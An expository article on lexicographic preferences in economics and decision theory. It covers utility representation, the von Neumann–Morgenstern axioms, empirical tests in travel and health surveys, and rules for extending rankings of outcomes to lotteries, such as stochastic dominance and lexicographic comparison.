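# Lexicographic preferences and the comparison of lotteries

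## Lexicographic rankings, lotteries and expected utility

Lexicographic preferences work like the order of words in a dictionary, where second letters matter only if the first letters match. An agent with such preferences compares options on its first consideration and uses the next one only to break ties, so no amount of the second can make up for any loss in the first. Economists usually assume instead that a person will always give up some of one good for enough of another, an idea that *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) traces back at least to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth.

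A worker who signs up for a year abroad might care first about coming home unhurt and second about coming home with savings. Each outcome (a fully described final result) then has two levels, health and money. Coming home unhurt with 10,000 euros beats coming home injured with a million. If the worker is unhurt in both outcomes, the one with larger savings is better. In general, a lexicographic ranking represents each outcome as a list of numbers, one for each level, with the most important level first. It ranks outcome *a* above outcome *b* if *a* has the larger number at the first place where the two lists differ.

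The term "lexicographic" is also used when outcomes have no levels. A student who ranks four schools from best to worst has a plain list, in which only each school's position matters. Lexicographic comparison applies only when chance is involved, for instance if the student compares two admission schemes by the probability of getting the top school and considers the second school only if those probabilities tie. The worker's ranking, by contrast, is lexicographic even without chance. The two settings are easy to confuse because a short list of outcomes with levels, written in order, looks just like the student's list.

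### When one number per outcome is enough

A utility function assigns a real number to every outcome so that one outcome gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so doubling or cubing them all would leave the preferences they represent unchanged.

A utility function can represent the worker's ranking, even though savings can vary continuously. One such function assigns m/(m + 10,000) to being injured with savings *m*, and the same number plus 1 to being unhurt with savings *m*. Every injured outcome gets less than 1 (about 0.99 with a million euros), every unhurt outcome gets at least 1, and more money gets a higher number within each group.

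If we replace the yes-or-no injury variable with a health score *x* that can be any real number, and let *y* be savings, the outcomes fill a plane. The agent ranks them by *x* first and *y* second. The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function, continuous or not, can represent this ranking.

Suppose such a function *u* existed. At a fixed health score *x*, the agent prefers savings of 1 to savings of 0, so u(x, 1) is larger than u(x, 0), and there is an interval of positive length between them. At any higher health score *z*, even (z, 0) is better than (x, 1), so the interval for *z* starts above the end of the interval for *x*. Every real number *x* therefore has its own interval, and no two of these intervals overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, and the fractions are countable, meaning that they can all be put in a numbered list. Picking one fraction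 from each interval would therefore give a numbered list of all the real numbers. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list exists, so *u* cannot exist.

A lexicographic ranking of the plane has no real-valued utility function because the function would need uncountably many non-overlapping intervals of positive length, and the real line has room for only countably many. The number of points is not the obstacle, since Cantor showed that the plane and the line have equally many.

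Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero, with the positive number winning when two are equally far away. No utility function represents this ranking, even though the tie-breaker has only two values, because each of the uncountably many pairs −x and x needs its own gap in utility. A utility function does exist when the two-valued criterion comes first and the continuous one second, as with the injured worker.

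Fishburn also proves a necessary and sufficient condition for a complete and transitive ranking to have a utility function. If we group together the outcomes that the agent finds equally good, some countable collection of these groups must have a member between any two different groups outside the collection. On the real number line, the fractions form such a collection. In the lexicographic plane, any outcome between two with the same health score must share that score, so the collection would need a member at every real health score, and there are uncountably many of these. Fishburn admits that the condition has no simple intuitive reading.

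Any ranking of a countable set of outcomes can be represented by a utility function, and Fishburn's proof shows how to build one. He lists the outcomes in any order, gives the first the number 0, and compares each later outcome with those already numbered. If the *m*-th outcome ranks above them all, it gets *m*; if it ranks below them all, it gets −*m*; if it ties with one, it gets the same number; otherwise it gets a fraction between the numbers of the outcomes ranked just above and just below it. Such a fraction always exists, so every outcome gets a number.

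For lexicographic rankings one can often write down an explicit formula. In one of Fishburn's exercises the first level is a positive whole number and the second a fraction from 0 to 1. The first plus half the second works as a score, whereas the plain sum gives (1, 1) and (2, 0) the same score, 2. Swapping the levels makes the exercise harder, because the first level then has no "next" value to stay below. One solution is to list the fractions from 0 to 1 and reserve an interval of length 1/2 for the first on the list, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. The intervals are placed along the line in the order of the fractions themselves, and the second level sets the position within each interval. They fit because their lengths add up to 1. With uncountably many values on the first level this method fails, because uncountably many positive lengths always add up to infinity.

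Actual records of health and money are rounded to some number of decimals, so they can take only countably many values. Debreu's obstacle thus comes from treating the first level as a continuum.

### Rankings built from yes-or-no questions

Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, call an ordered list of desirable properties a checklist. Their example is a used-car buyer who starts with a maximum price, then looks for a manual gearbox, then a sports car, then an Italian one. At each step the buyer rejects the remaining cars that lack the property, unless they all lack it. An earlier property always takes priority over later ones, so a checklist is a lexicographic ranking in which every level has only two values.

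Such lists are remarkably economical. Each additional question doubles the number of distinctions, so twenty questions can separate 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, grades of outcome. Mandler and colleagues prove the converse too: an agent with *n* grades of outcome needs only the smallest number *k* of questions for which 2 to the power of *k* is at least *n*. For eight outcomes numbered from 8 (best) down to 1, three are enough:

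1. Is it 8, 7, 6 or 5?
2. Is it 8, 7, 4 or 3?
3. Is it 8, 6, 4 or 2?

The answers are yes, yes, no for outcome 7 and yes, no, yes for outcome 6, so 7 ranks above 6 at the second question. The answers are in effect the digits of a binary number.

That construction does not depend on how the agent arrived at the ranking of the eight outcomes. Over finitely many options, even a person who weighs price against comfort can be described as going down a list and never making a trade-off. The fact that a ranking has a lexicographic description is therefore weak evidence about how the agent thinks.

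Even an endless checklist yields a utility function, provided that its questions come in a sequence (first, second, third and so on). Mandler and colleagues write it out. Score 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and add up the scores with shrinking weights:

u(x) = p₁(x)/3 + p₂(x)/9 + p₃(x)/27 + …

where pᵢ(x) is the score on question *i*. All the weights after the *i*-th add up to only half of the *i*-th weight, so no run of later answers can overturn an earlier one. Halving the weights at each step would work for a finite list but not for an endless one, because one yes followed by nothing but noes would then tie with one no followed by nothing but yeses.

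Combined with Debreu's result, the formula rules out any checklist for the lexicographic plane. To compare two health scores by yes-or-no questions, an agent can ask of each fraction in turn whether the score is at least that large. Finitely many questions are enough to distinguish two different scores, but if the scores are equal, the agent would have to finish an infinite list before it could ask about money to break the tie.

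### Lotteries and the four axioms

So far every outcome has been certain. Decision theorists represent chance with lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities that sum to 1. For example, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) stands for a 20% chance of one outcome, a 50% chance of another and a 30% chance of a third. Lotteries can also be mixed. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, mixes (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) by playing the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The chance of the first outcome is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the mixture is itself a lottery, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

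In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked when an agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented by expected utility. The modern form of their answer uses four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called this condition "very dubious", as quoted by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*.

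*Transitivity* means that if the agent finds *x* at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, then it finds *x* at least as good as *z*.

Under *independence*, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their order. If the worker prefers contract A to contract B, the worker also prefers a coin flip between A and staying at home to a coin flip between B and staying at home.

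*Continuity* requires that if *x* is strictly better than *y* and *y* is strictly better than *z*, then some mixture of *x* and *z* is exactly as good as *y*. Many writers call it the Archimedean axiom.

The theorem needs the word "strictly". Li, who checked a version of it in the proof assistant Lean, states continuity in another common form, in which one mixture of *x* and *z* is strictly better than *y* and another is strictly worse, but applies it even where *y* ties with *x*. Some mixture of *x* and *z* would then have to be better than *x* itself, which independence forbids because mixing *x* with something worse always makes it worse. Li's axioms can therefore be satisfied only by an agent that finds all lotteries equally good.

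Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries this way satisfies all four axioms.

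We can construct utilities from the axioms by first assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. This *p* is the outcome's utility. By independence, the agent is also indifferent to replacing the outcome with its gamble inside any larger lottery. If *p* is 0.8, a lottery with a 50% chance of the middle outcome and a 50% chance of the worst is therefore as good as a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst. Every lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers the lottery that gives the larger chance of the best.

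Only the choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Blume and colleagues state that another set of numbers represents the same preferences if and only if it comes from the old one by multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as Fahrenheit comes from Celsius. Cubing the numbers would preserve the ranking of sure outcomes but change the ranking of lotteries.

### What happened to the fourth axiom

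Theorists considered dropping the continuity axiom early on. Blume and colleagues point to a passing mention of lexicographic utility on page 631 of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, and they repeat a complaint that economists may have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. According to Nakamura, a later contributor to the theory, Melvin Hausner was the first to work out what follows without continuity, in 1954. He replaced the single number with a vector of expected utilities that the agent compares level by level. Hausner's paper appeared in *Decision Processes*, as did Debreu's. Suppes (1955), reviewing the volume, describes it as the product of a seminar held in Santa Monica in the summer of 1952.

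Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that any complete and transitive ranking of a set can be represented by lists of real numbers in dictionary order, although the lists may have to be infinitely long. The set need not consist of lotteries. For the lexicographic plane, lists of two numbers are enough. Fishburn surveyed the subject in *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules* (1974).

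### From sure outcomes to lotteries

Suppose the worker's year can end in four ways, ranked from best to worst: unhurt with 50,000 euros, unhurt with 10,000, injured with 50,000, and injured with 10,000. An office job pays 10,000 with no risk of injury, and an offshore job pays 50,000 with a 5% risk of injury.

One worker has utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four outcomes. The offshore job has an expected utility of 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9 and the office job 2, so this worker goes offshore. A second worker has utilities 100, 99, 1 and 0. The offshore job now has an expected utility of 95.05 and the office job 99, so this worker stays in the office, but would go offshore if the risk of injury fell below 1 in 99. A third worker refuses the offshore job at any risk above zero and takes it at zero. This worker's preferences violate continuity, because the office job ranks strictly between 50,000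 unhurt and 50,000 injured, yet no mixture of those two is exactly as good as the office job.

All three rank the four outcomes in the same lexicographic order, so asking them about sure outcomes could not tell them apart. The order settles a choice between lotteries when one stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each rank or better, and a higher chance for some rank. Neither job dominates the other, because the offshore job has a better chance of the top outcome but a worse chance of avoiding injury. To choose between them, an agent needs a rule that extends its ranking of outcomes to lotteries, and there is more than one candidate.

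## Checking whether preferences are lexicographic

The three workers make the same choices among sure outcomes, so anyone who wants to model a person with a lexicographic ranking also has to check that person's choices between lotteries.

### Non-compensation

Fishburn published the first axioms for lexicographic rankings of sure outcomes in 1975. The central axiom, non-compensation, requires an agent's preference between two outcomes to depend only on which considerations favor each outcome, not on the size of the differences. For example, if a worker prefers a slightly better health score to an extra 1,000 euros, the worker must also prefer it to an extra million.

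Preferences can be non-compensatory without being lexicographic. For example, an agent who prefers whichever outcome is better on more considerations ignores the size of the differences. With three considerations, this agent prefers (3, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 3), (2, 1, 3) to (1, 3, 2), and (1, 3, 2) to (3, 2, 1), so the preferences are cyclic.

Transitivity rules out the circle. Strong monotonicity is also needed, meaning that improving an outcome on one consideration and leaving the others unchanged always makes it better. With two considerations, these conditions and non-compensation leave only lexicographic rankings. Suppose the agent finds (2, 1) and (1, 2) equally good. By non-compensation, (3, 1) and (1, 2) are also equally good, because each outcome is still ahead on the same consideration as before. By transitivity, (3, 1) and (2, 1) are equally good, which contradicts strong monotonicity.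 The agent therefore cannot treat conflicts as ties, so one consideration must decide every conflict, however large the loss on the other.

With more considerations, Fishburn's proof follows Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. The considerations correspond to voters, one of them is a dictator, and when two options tie on it, the next one dictates. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) quotes Fishburn's phrase for this, a "hierarchy of dictators".

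A consideration that beats two others one at a time also beats them together, provided it has a middle value. Suppose each option is scored from 1 to 3 on three considerations. Then (3, 1, 1) is better than (2, 2, 1) because the first consideration beats the second, and (2, 2, 1) is better than (1, 2, 2) because the first beats the third. By transitivity, (3, 1, 1) is better than (1, 2, 2). This argument fails for yes-or-no considerations, which have no middle value. An agent who gives three of them weights of 4, 3 and 2 satisfies non-compensation and transitivity, but the second and third together (5) beat the first (4). A tester who uses yes-or-no considerations should therefore test combinations too.

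Fishburn's theorem covers only certain sets of outcomes. *Characterizing lexicographic preferences* (Petri and Voorneveld, 2016) replaces this restriction with a robustness axiom. Roughly, if many considerations favour *x* over *y* and only a few oppose it, turning one favourable consideration into a tie must not produce the opposite preference. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 allow this kind of reversal, because the second and third considerations together outweigh the first, but if either becomes a tie, the first outweighs the other.

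*Lexicographic Preferences over Random Availability Functions* (Lahiri 2025) uses even simpler axioms. In its example, an office worker chooses between two sandwich wagons, each with some probability of still having fish and some probability of still having chicken, and looks first at the probability of the favourite sandwich. Lahiri assumes strong monotonicity and that a preference depends only on the first place where two options differ and which of them is ahead there. Wagons A and B can be compared using an imaginary wagon C that matches A everywhere except at that first place, where it matches B. Monotonicity ranks A against C, and the second axiom then ranks A against B the same way. The proof is short because the second axiom takes the order of importance as given and comes close to assuming the conclusion. Fishburn's theorem derives the order from axioms that don't include one.

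### What goes wrong without each axiom

Goswami and colleagues use conditions weaker than non-compensation. A tester can mostly check these conditions on two considerations at a time, with all the others at zero. One of them, mild continuity, requires that a strict preference between two outcomes that differ on every consideration still hold after small enough changes to both. Lexicographic rankings satisfy this condition. For example, (3, 1) beats (2, 9) and still does after small enough changes to both. Lexicographic rankings are discontinuous only where outcomes tie on a higher level. For example, (3, 1) beats (3, 0), but any increase in the 3 in (3, 0) reverses the ranking.

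Another condition applies to sets of outcomes where everything outside the set is better than everything inside. If such a set includes its own edge and contains two outcomes, each ahead of the other on one consideration, it must also contain a slightly improved version of each, with a small gain on the consideration where that outcome lags. An agent who trades off smoothly violates this condition, because an outcome on the edge leaves the set as soon as it improves. For a lexicographic agent who puts health first, the set is a strip, such as all outcomes with a health score of at most 5, and extra money never takes an outcome out of it.

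For each of the four conditions, Goswami and colleagues give a ranking that fails it and meets the other three:

| Condition | A ranking that fails only this one |
|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | The agent cares about the first consideration alone and leaves ties unbroken. |
| Mild continuity | The agent compares the largest number in each outcome, whichever consideration it belongs to, and then the next largest. (4, 2) beats (1, 4) but loses to (1, 4.01). |
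| Small gains stay inside the set | The agent adds up the numbers. |
| Adding the same amounts of other considerations to both outcomes never reverses a preference | The agent is lexicographic while the first consideration is zero, but adds up the other two once it is positive. (0, 6, 4) beats (0, 3, 8), yet (1, 3, 8) beats (1, 6, 4). |

The last row matters most when designing a test, because an agent can look lexicographic in every comparison of two considerations and still trade them off once a third is present. A test also needs to check completeness and transitivity separately, because an agent who treats every conflict as a tie meets all four conditions.

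Goswami and colleagues think the lexicographic ranking is unreasonable mainly at the margin, where a tiny loss on the first level outweighs a huge gain on the second, so a tester should look for violations there. Many real choices don't involve such small differences on the first level. In their example, one Samsung phone costs 479.99 Canadian dollars and stores 64 gigabytes, and another costs 599.99 and stores 128. A buyer who goes by price first picks the cheaper phone, and would still do so if the other were slightly discounted. If all the options differ this much in price, a lexicographic model can predict well even for a buyer who would pay one dollar more for the extra storage.

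### Shrinking the risk

For lotteries, the test is to offer smaller and smaller chances of the worse result on the first level. Start with the offshore job at zero risk of injury, to make sure that the worker wants the money at all. Then offer it at a risk of 1 in 20, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on, always against the safe office job. A worker who accepts at any risk above zero is trading health for money. (The worker may also be rounding a tiny risk down to zero, which is a different rule with problems of its own.)

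Suppose the worker maximises expected utility. Let G be the utility gained by having 50,000 euros instead of 10,000 when unhurt, and L the utility lost by being injured with 50,000 instead of unhurt with 10,000. The worker accepts a risk *p* of injury when (1 − p) × G is larger than p × L, or equivalently when *p* is below G/(G + L). For the second worker, G is 1 and L is 98, so the cut-off is 1 in 99. If someone refuses a risk of 1 in a million, L must be at least 999,999 times G. The refusal gives a lower bound on the exchange rate but doesn't show whether the rate is finite.

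### Four lookalikes

**A steep exchange rate.** Suppose each 10,000 euros is worth 1 unit of utility and an injury lowers utility by 1,000. At a 5% risk of injury, this worker turns down salaries of 50,000, 100,000 and 500,000 euros but accepts anything above 510,000. At a salary of 50,000 euros, the worker accepts any risk below 1 in 250. A survey that stops at a salary of 100,000 euros and a risk of 1 in 100 would record only refusals. To avoid this, the survey has to offer much higher pay and much lower risks than seem natural.

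**Value that levels off.** The utility function in the previous section, m/(m + 10,000) plus 1 for being unhurt, ranks sure outcomes exactly as a lexicographic worker does. But if the worker maximises its expected value, the office job is worth 1.5 and the offshore job about 1.83 minus the risk of injury, so the worker goes offshore at any risk below one third. Raising the offshore pay without limit moves this cut-off only to one half. No salary would make the worker accept a 60% risk, but a high enough salary would make them accept any risk below one half. Knutsson (2016) calls this case lexical, but notes that some philosophers would not. The label hardly matters for sure outcomes, but it does for lotteries, where this worker and a lexicographic one behave quite differently. Only the shrinking-risk test separates them.

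A threshold can make preferences look lexicographic. A worker who needs 10,000 euros to cover the bills, has no use for more, and already earns that much in an office will refuse an offshore job at any positive risk. But the same worker would be indifferent at zero risk, and might accept some danger if the office job paid only 5,000. The test must therefore vary the starting point as well as the stakes. Thresholds can also apply to the higher consideration. Knutsson cites Justin Klocksiem's view that pain is lexically worse than discomfort, with the break at a certain intensity, and that discomforts can be traded freely against each other. Questions only about broken legs would not reveal these trade-offs.

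Knutsson's distinction between strong and weak forms leads to the same advice. In the strong form, any amount of the worse thing, however small, outweighs any amount of the milder one. In the weak form, some amount of the worse thing does, but that amount may be enormous. Refusing to trade a limb for money supports only the weak form. A test of the strong form must use the smallest first-level loss the person can notice.

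Another check uses a sequence of small steps. If a person holds that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, they can be shown a series of harms that runs from torture to mild discomfort, each slightly milder than the last. If they agree at every step that enough of the milder harm is at least as bad as any given amount of the harm before it, then by transitivity enough mild discomfort is at least as bad as the torture. They must either give up the original claim or name a step where they disagree. Gustaf Arrhenius used this argument against lexical rankings in general. Knutsson reports Erik Carlson's reply that calling every step marginal already assumes that no lexical break lies there. The sequence is a useful test of one person's consistency whichever of them is right.

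People who are tired or confused may pick the cheapest option each time to get through a questionnaire. Their answers look lexicographic, but they would accept trade-offs if they thought about the choices. To detect this, researchers check whether the pattern becomes more common as the survey goes on and whether it changes when the questions become easier.

### Surveys of travellers, patients and buyers

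Stated-choice surveys ask people to choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, such as a slow, cheap trip and a fast, expensive one. Some respondents always decide by the same feature. *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* (Hess, Rose and Polak, 2010) reanalyses a 2004 Danish survey in which 2,197 respondents each made up to eight usable choices between two routes that differed only in time and cost. Of these respondents, 15.9% always chose the cheaper route and 5.7% always chose the faster one. Someone choosing by coin toss eight times would produce each pattern with a probability of 1 in 256, so chance does not explain these percentages.

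Respondents who always choose the cheaper route, or always the faster one, make the value of time hard to estimate. If the faster route saves ten minutes and costs 10 kroner more, choosing it implies that an hour is worth at least 60 kroner to the respondent, and rejecting it implies at most 60. Respondents who switch between routes give both an upper and a lower bound. Someone who always takes the cheaper route gives only an upper bound, so we cannot tell from the data whether they place a low value on time or are unwilling to trade money for time at all. When Hess and colleagues left out the respondents who always chose the cheaper route, the estimated value of an hour rose by 48%, from 37.92 to 56.12 kroner. Leaving out those who always chose the faster one lowered the original estimate by 25%.

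Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, studied why some people always choose by one feature. They used three Norwegian surveys in which respondents worked through several sequences of six or nine choices, with a new feature in each sequence. Within a sequence, 21–24% of car commuters always chose by one feature, as did 26–33% of the Oslo respondents, 22–30% of bus passengers in the town of Tønsberg and 41% of car users there. Far fewer chose by the same feature in every sequence. Only 8.3% of the car commuters chose by travel time in all three, and 5.8% of the Oslo respondents chose by price throughout.

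The trade-offs on offer were often small. One sample question offered a 33-minute trip for €1.80 or a 27-minute trip for €2.26. Leaving aside a difference in traffic information, anyone who values an hour at more than €4.60 would take the faster trip, whether or not they would ever trade time for money. Killi and colleagues conclude that most one-feature answers came from steep exchange rates and too narrow a range of prices and times. In the commuter survey, 77% of these answers came from people who had rated the range on their chosen feature "very important", against 42% among the others. This is weak evidence, because people with true lexicographic preferences would give the same rating. The link with income is stronger evidence. Richer respondents were more likely to choose by time and poorer ones by price, as one would expect if they traded at different rates. One-feature answers did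 not become more common towards the end of the surveys, which counts against fatigue as an explanation. They were sometimes most common in the first sequence, so Killi and colleagues could not rule out that some people simplified while learning the task.

The most direct test is to keep changing the offer to see whether the person eventually trades. Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, asked 203 university students to choose between future health states that differed in timing and duration, and adjusted each question to the previous answer. Only one student never traded. This is strong evidence that a fixed list of questions exaggerates how common lexicographic preferences are, although students deciding about the timing of ill health may not represent people deciding about death or the loss of a forest.

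In a study of out-of-hours care by family doctors, *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, 45% of respondents showed signs of a dominant feature. Both the complexity of the questions and the respondents' past experience played a part, so simplification probably doesn't explain the whole result. Rosenberger, Peterson and colleagues (2001), in *Dispositions for Lexicographic Preferences of Environmental Goods*, found that people who see protecting nature as a duty tend to use non-compensatory rules. Protest votes can also be mistaken for lexicographic preferences. In a South Yorkshire survey about a new tram, 46 of 99 car users chose the car every time, and Hess and colleagues suspect that some were voting against the project because its construction noise had annoyed them.

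Whether a lexicographic rule fits also depends on which rules it is compared with. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, had 69 business students rate 16 laptops and classed two-thirds of the students as lexicographic in some form. Only 14 followed the standard rule, and 28 needed a version with thresholds, in which, for instance, a buyer ranks Dell and Compaq equally and puts both above an unbranded machine. The procedure chose a weighted sum only if it fitted significantly better, which favoured lexicographic rules because there were only 16 ratings per person. By contrast, *Establishing the relevance of noncompensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* reports that, in the Dutch national value-of-time surveys of 1988 and 1997, lexicographic and threshold rules added hardly anything to what weighted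 sums could explain, particularly weighted sums that allow for loss aversion.

### Step-by-step rules for gambles

Psychologists have also proposed that people choose between gambles one feature at a time. In 1969 Amos Tversky described the lexicographic semiorder, in which the second feature decides the choice whenever the difference on the first is below a threshold. This rule can produce circular preferences. With a threshold of 10, (0, 3) beats (8, 2) and (8, 2) beats (16, 1) on the second feature, but (16, 1) beats (0, 3) on the first. Tversky found such cycles in choices between gambles, though Goswami and colleagues note that later experiments, including one by Michael Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez in 2007, do not find conclusive support for them.

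The best-known descendant is the priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006. For gambles with gains it has three steps:

1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher one.
2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of the smallest gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower one.
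3. Otherwise take the gamble with the higher largest gain.

The heuristic reproduces the Allais paradox, a well-known violation of independence. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The smallest gains differ by a million, which is more than a tenth of 5 million, so step 1 picks the sure million. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. Here both smallest gains are zero and their probabilities differ by only one percentage point, so step 3 picks the 5 million. Brandstätter and colleagues reported that the heuristic predicted majority choices in several published sets of problems better than cumulative prospect theory, the leading model with trade-offs.

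Birnbaum answered in 2008 that the comparison was unfair because the rival models' parameters had not been fitted to the data. Once fitted, those models did as well as the heuristic or better. Birnbaum also designed tests that do not depend on parameters. For example, participants might choose between a chance *p* of 100 euros, otherwise 5, and the same chance *p* of 60 euros, otherwise 20. The smallest gains differ by 15, so the heuristic picks the second gamble whatever *p* is. In experiments of this type, most participants took the safer gamble when *p* was small and switched to the riskier one when *p* was large, so they were combining probabilities with prizes. I think this is stronger evidence than a count of correct predictions, because a rule that stops at the smallest gain cannot produce the switch, whatever its thresholds.

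Even if the heuristic were correct, it would not imply that people's preferences over outcomes are lexicographic. It compares the features of a gamble in a fixed order, and every outcome in these experiments is an amount of money.

### What no finite set of choices can show

A single reliable acceptance refutes absolute priority, at least in the range where the person accepted, but no number of refusals can prove it. Reliability matters because more than half of the Danish respondents accepted one price for time and rejected a better one at another point.

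Kohli and Jedidi give the exact condition under which a weighted sum reproduces a lexicographic ranking of sure outcomes. The smallest step on each feature, times its weight, must exceed the most that all less important features can add together. With three features that can each take the values 0, 10 and 99, weights of 109, 10 and 1 are enough, because the smallest step on the first feature adds 1,090 and the other two together add at most 1,089. A buyer with these weights would rank all 27 products in the same order as a lexicographic buyer, who makes no trade-offs between features.

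The same holds for any finite list of choices between lotteries. Suppose each level has its own expected utility. A weighted sum of the two levels matches every choice the lexicographic agent makes if the weight on the first level exceeds the largest second-level difference in the list divided by the smallest non-zero first-level difference. Adding a choice with a smaller risk may require a larger weight, but a finite weight will always be enough.

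## Extending a ranking of outcomes to lotteries

Schools and university housing offices often ask applicants to rank the options, then use a lottery to decide who gets what. Applicants also have preferences between lotteries, but these are harder to ask about, so schools and housing offices usually have only the ranked lists. To compare lotteries on an applicant's behalf, they need a rule for extending the applicant's list to lotteries, called a lottery extension. Under the definition in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice* (2016), an extension may leave some pairs of lotteries unranked.

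Suppose a student ranks three schools, a, b and c, from best to worst. Lottery P gives chances of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and lottery Q gives (0.4, 0.6, 0), so P offers a slightly better chance of a, while Q rules out c. *Incentive properties for ordinal mechanisms* (Cho, 2016) uses stochastic dominance, downward lexicographic comparison and upward lexicographic comparison to study whether people gain by misreporting their rankings. Each of these three rules for comparing lotteries gives a different result for P and Q.

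### Stochastic dominance

One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, its probability of yielding that outcome or a better one is at least as high as the other's, and for at least one outcome it is higher.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a or b | 0.5 | 1 |

The total for all three schools is always 1, so two rows are enough. P has the higher total in the first row and Q in the second, so neither dominates and the rule does not rank them. A third lottery R, with chances (0.5, 0.5, 0), has totals of 0.5 and 1 and dominates both.

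Stochastic dominance ranks a pair only when every utility function that fits the student's list would agree. Let a have utility 1 and c utility 0, and let *v* be the utility of b, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Then

expected utility = (1 − v) × (chance of a) + v × (chance of a or b).

Both weights are positive, so a lottery that is ahead in both rows has the higher expected utility whatever *v* is. When each lottery is ahead in one row, the ranking depends on *v*. P has an expected utility of 0.5 and Q has 0.4 + 0.6v, so P ranks higher only if *v* is below 1/6. Each extra outcome adds a row, and the weights are the utility differences between neighbouring outcomes.

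Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, define dominance directly as this agreement among utility functions. According to *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024), a planner who sees only the rankings can make exactly these comparisons without ambiguity.

Stochastic dominance can be justified without expected utility. Cho (2012), in *Probabilistic Assignment*, assumes only that preferences are transitive and that moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a lottery. Moving 0.1 from b to a turns Q into R, and moving 0.5 from c to b turns P into R. A series of such moves can turn any lottery into any other that dominates it. Every extension that meets Cho's two conditions therefore ranks a lottery above any lottery it dominates, so even a student who rejects independence or continuity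 has reason to accept these comparisons.

Dominance settles fewer comparisons as the list gets longer. If we pick two lotteries over *n* outcomes at random, with all lotteries equally likely, the probability that one dominates the other is 2/n, which is 2/3 for three schools and 1/10 for twenty. With three schools, the two totals of a random lottery behave like the smaller and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. Two lotteries use four such numbers, and the three ways to split them into pairs are equally likely. Dominance fails in only one of the three, where one lottery has both the smallest and the largest number.

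### Reading from the top or from the bottom

The downward rule ranks the lottery with the higher chance of the best outcome first. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of the second-best outcome, then the third, and so on. P ranks first because its chance of the best outcome is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the other lottery.

The upward rule ranks the lottery with the lower chance of the worst outcome higher. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of the second-worst outcome, and so on up the list. It ranks Q above P because Q has no chance of c, while P has a chance of 0.5.

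Both rules ignore how large the differences in probability are. *Local Sufficiency for Partial Strategyproofness* (2020) explains that under the downward rule, an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of a better outcome outweighs a large increase in the chance of a worse one. The student would therefore give up Q for (0.401, 0, 0.599), and would give up a guaranteed place at b for a lottery that gives a with a one-in-a-million chance and c otherwise. Under the upward rule, the student would choose a guaranteed place at b over a lottery that gives c with a one-in-a-million chance and a otherwise.

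The upward rule is equivalent to reversing the student's list, applying the downward rule, and then reversing the resulting ranking of lotteries. With c at the top of the reversed list, the downward rule ranks P above Q because P has the higher chance of c, so the upward rule ranks Q above P.

Both rules can also be applied using the table of totals. The downward rule ranks two lotteries by the first row from the top in which they differ, and the upward rule by the first from the bottom. This gives the same result as comparing single chances. For the downward rule, when all higher rows tie, a difference in the total is a difference in the chance of one outcome. For the upward rule, the total for a or b is 1 minus the chance of c, so a higher total means a lower chance of c. A dominating lottery has the higher total in every row where the two lotteries differ, so both rules rank it higher.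 Two different lotteries must differ in some row, so neither rule ranks them as equal. Each rule therefore completes stochastic dominance, preserving all its comparisons and strictly ranking all the remaining pairs.

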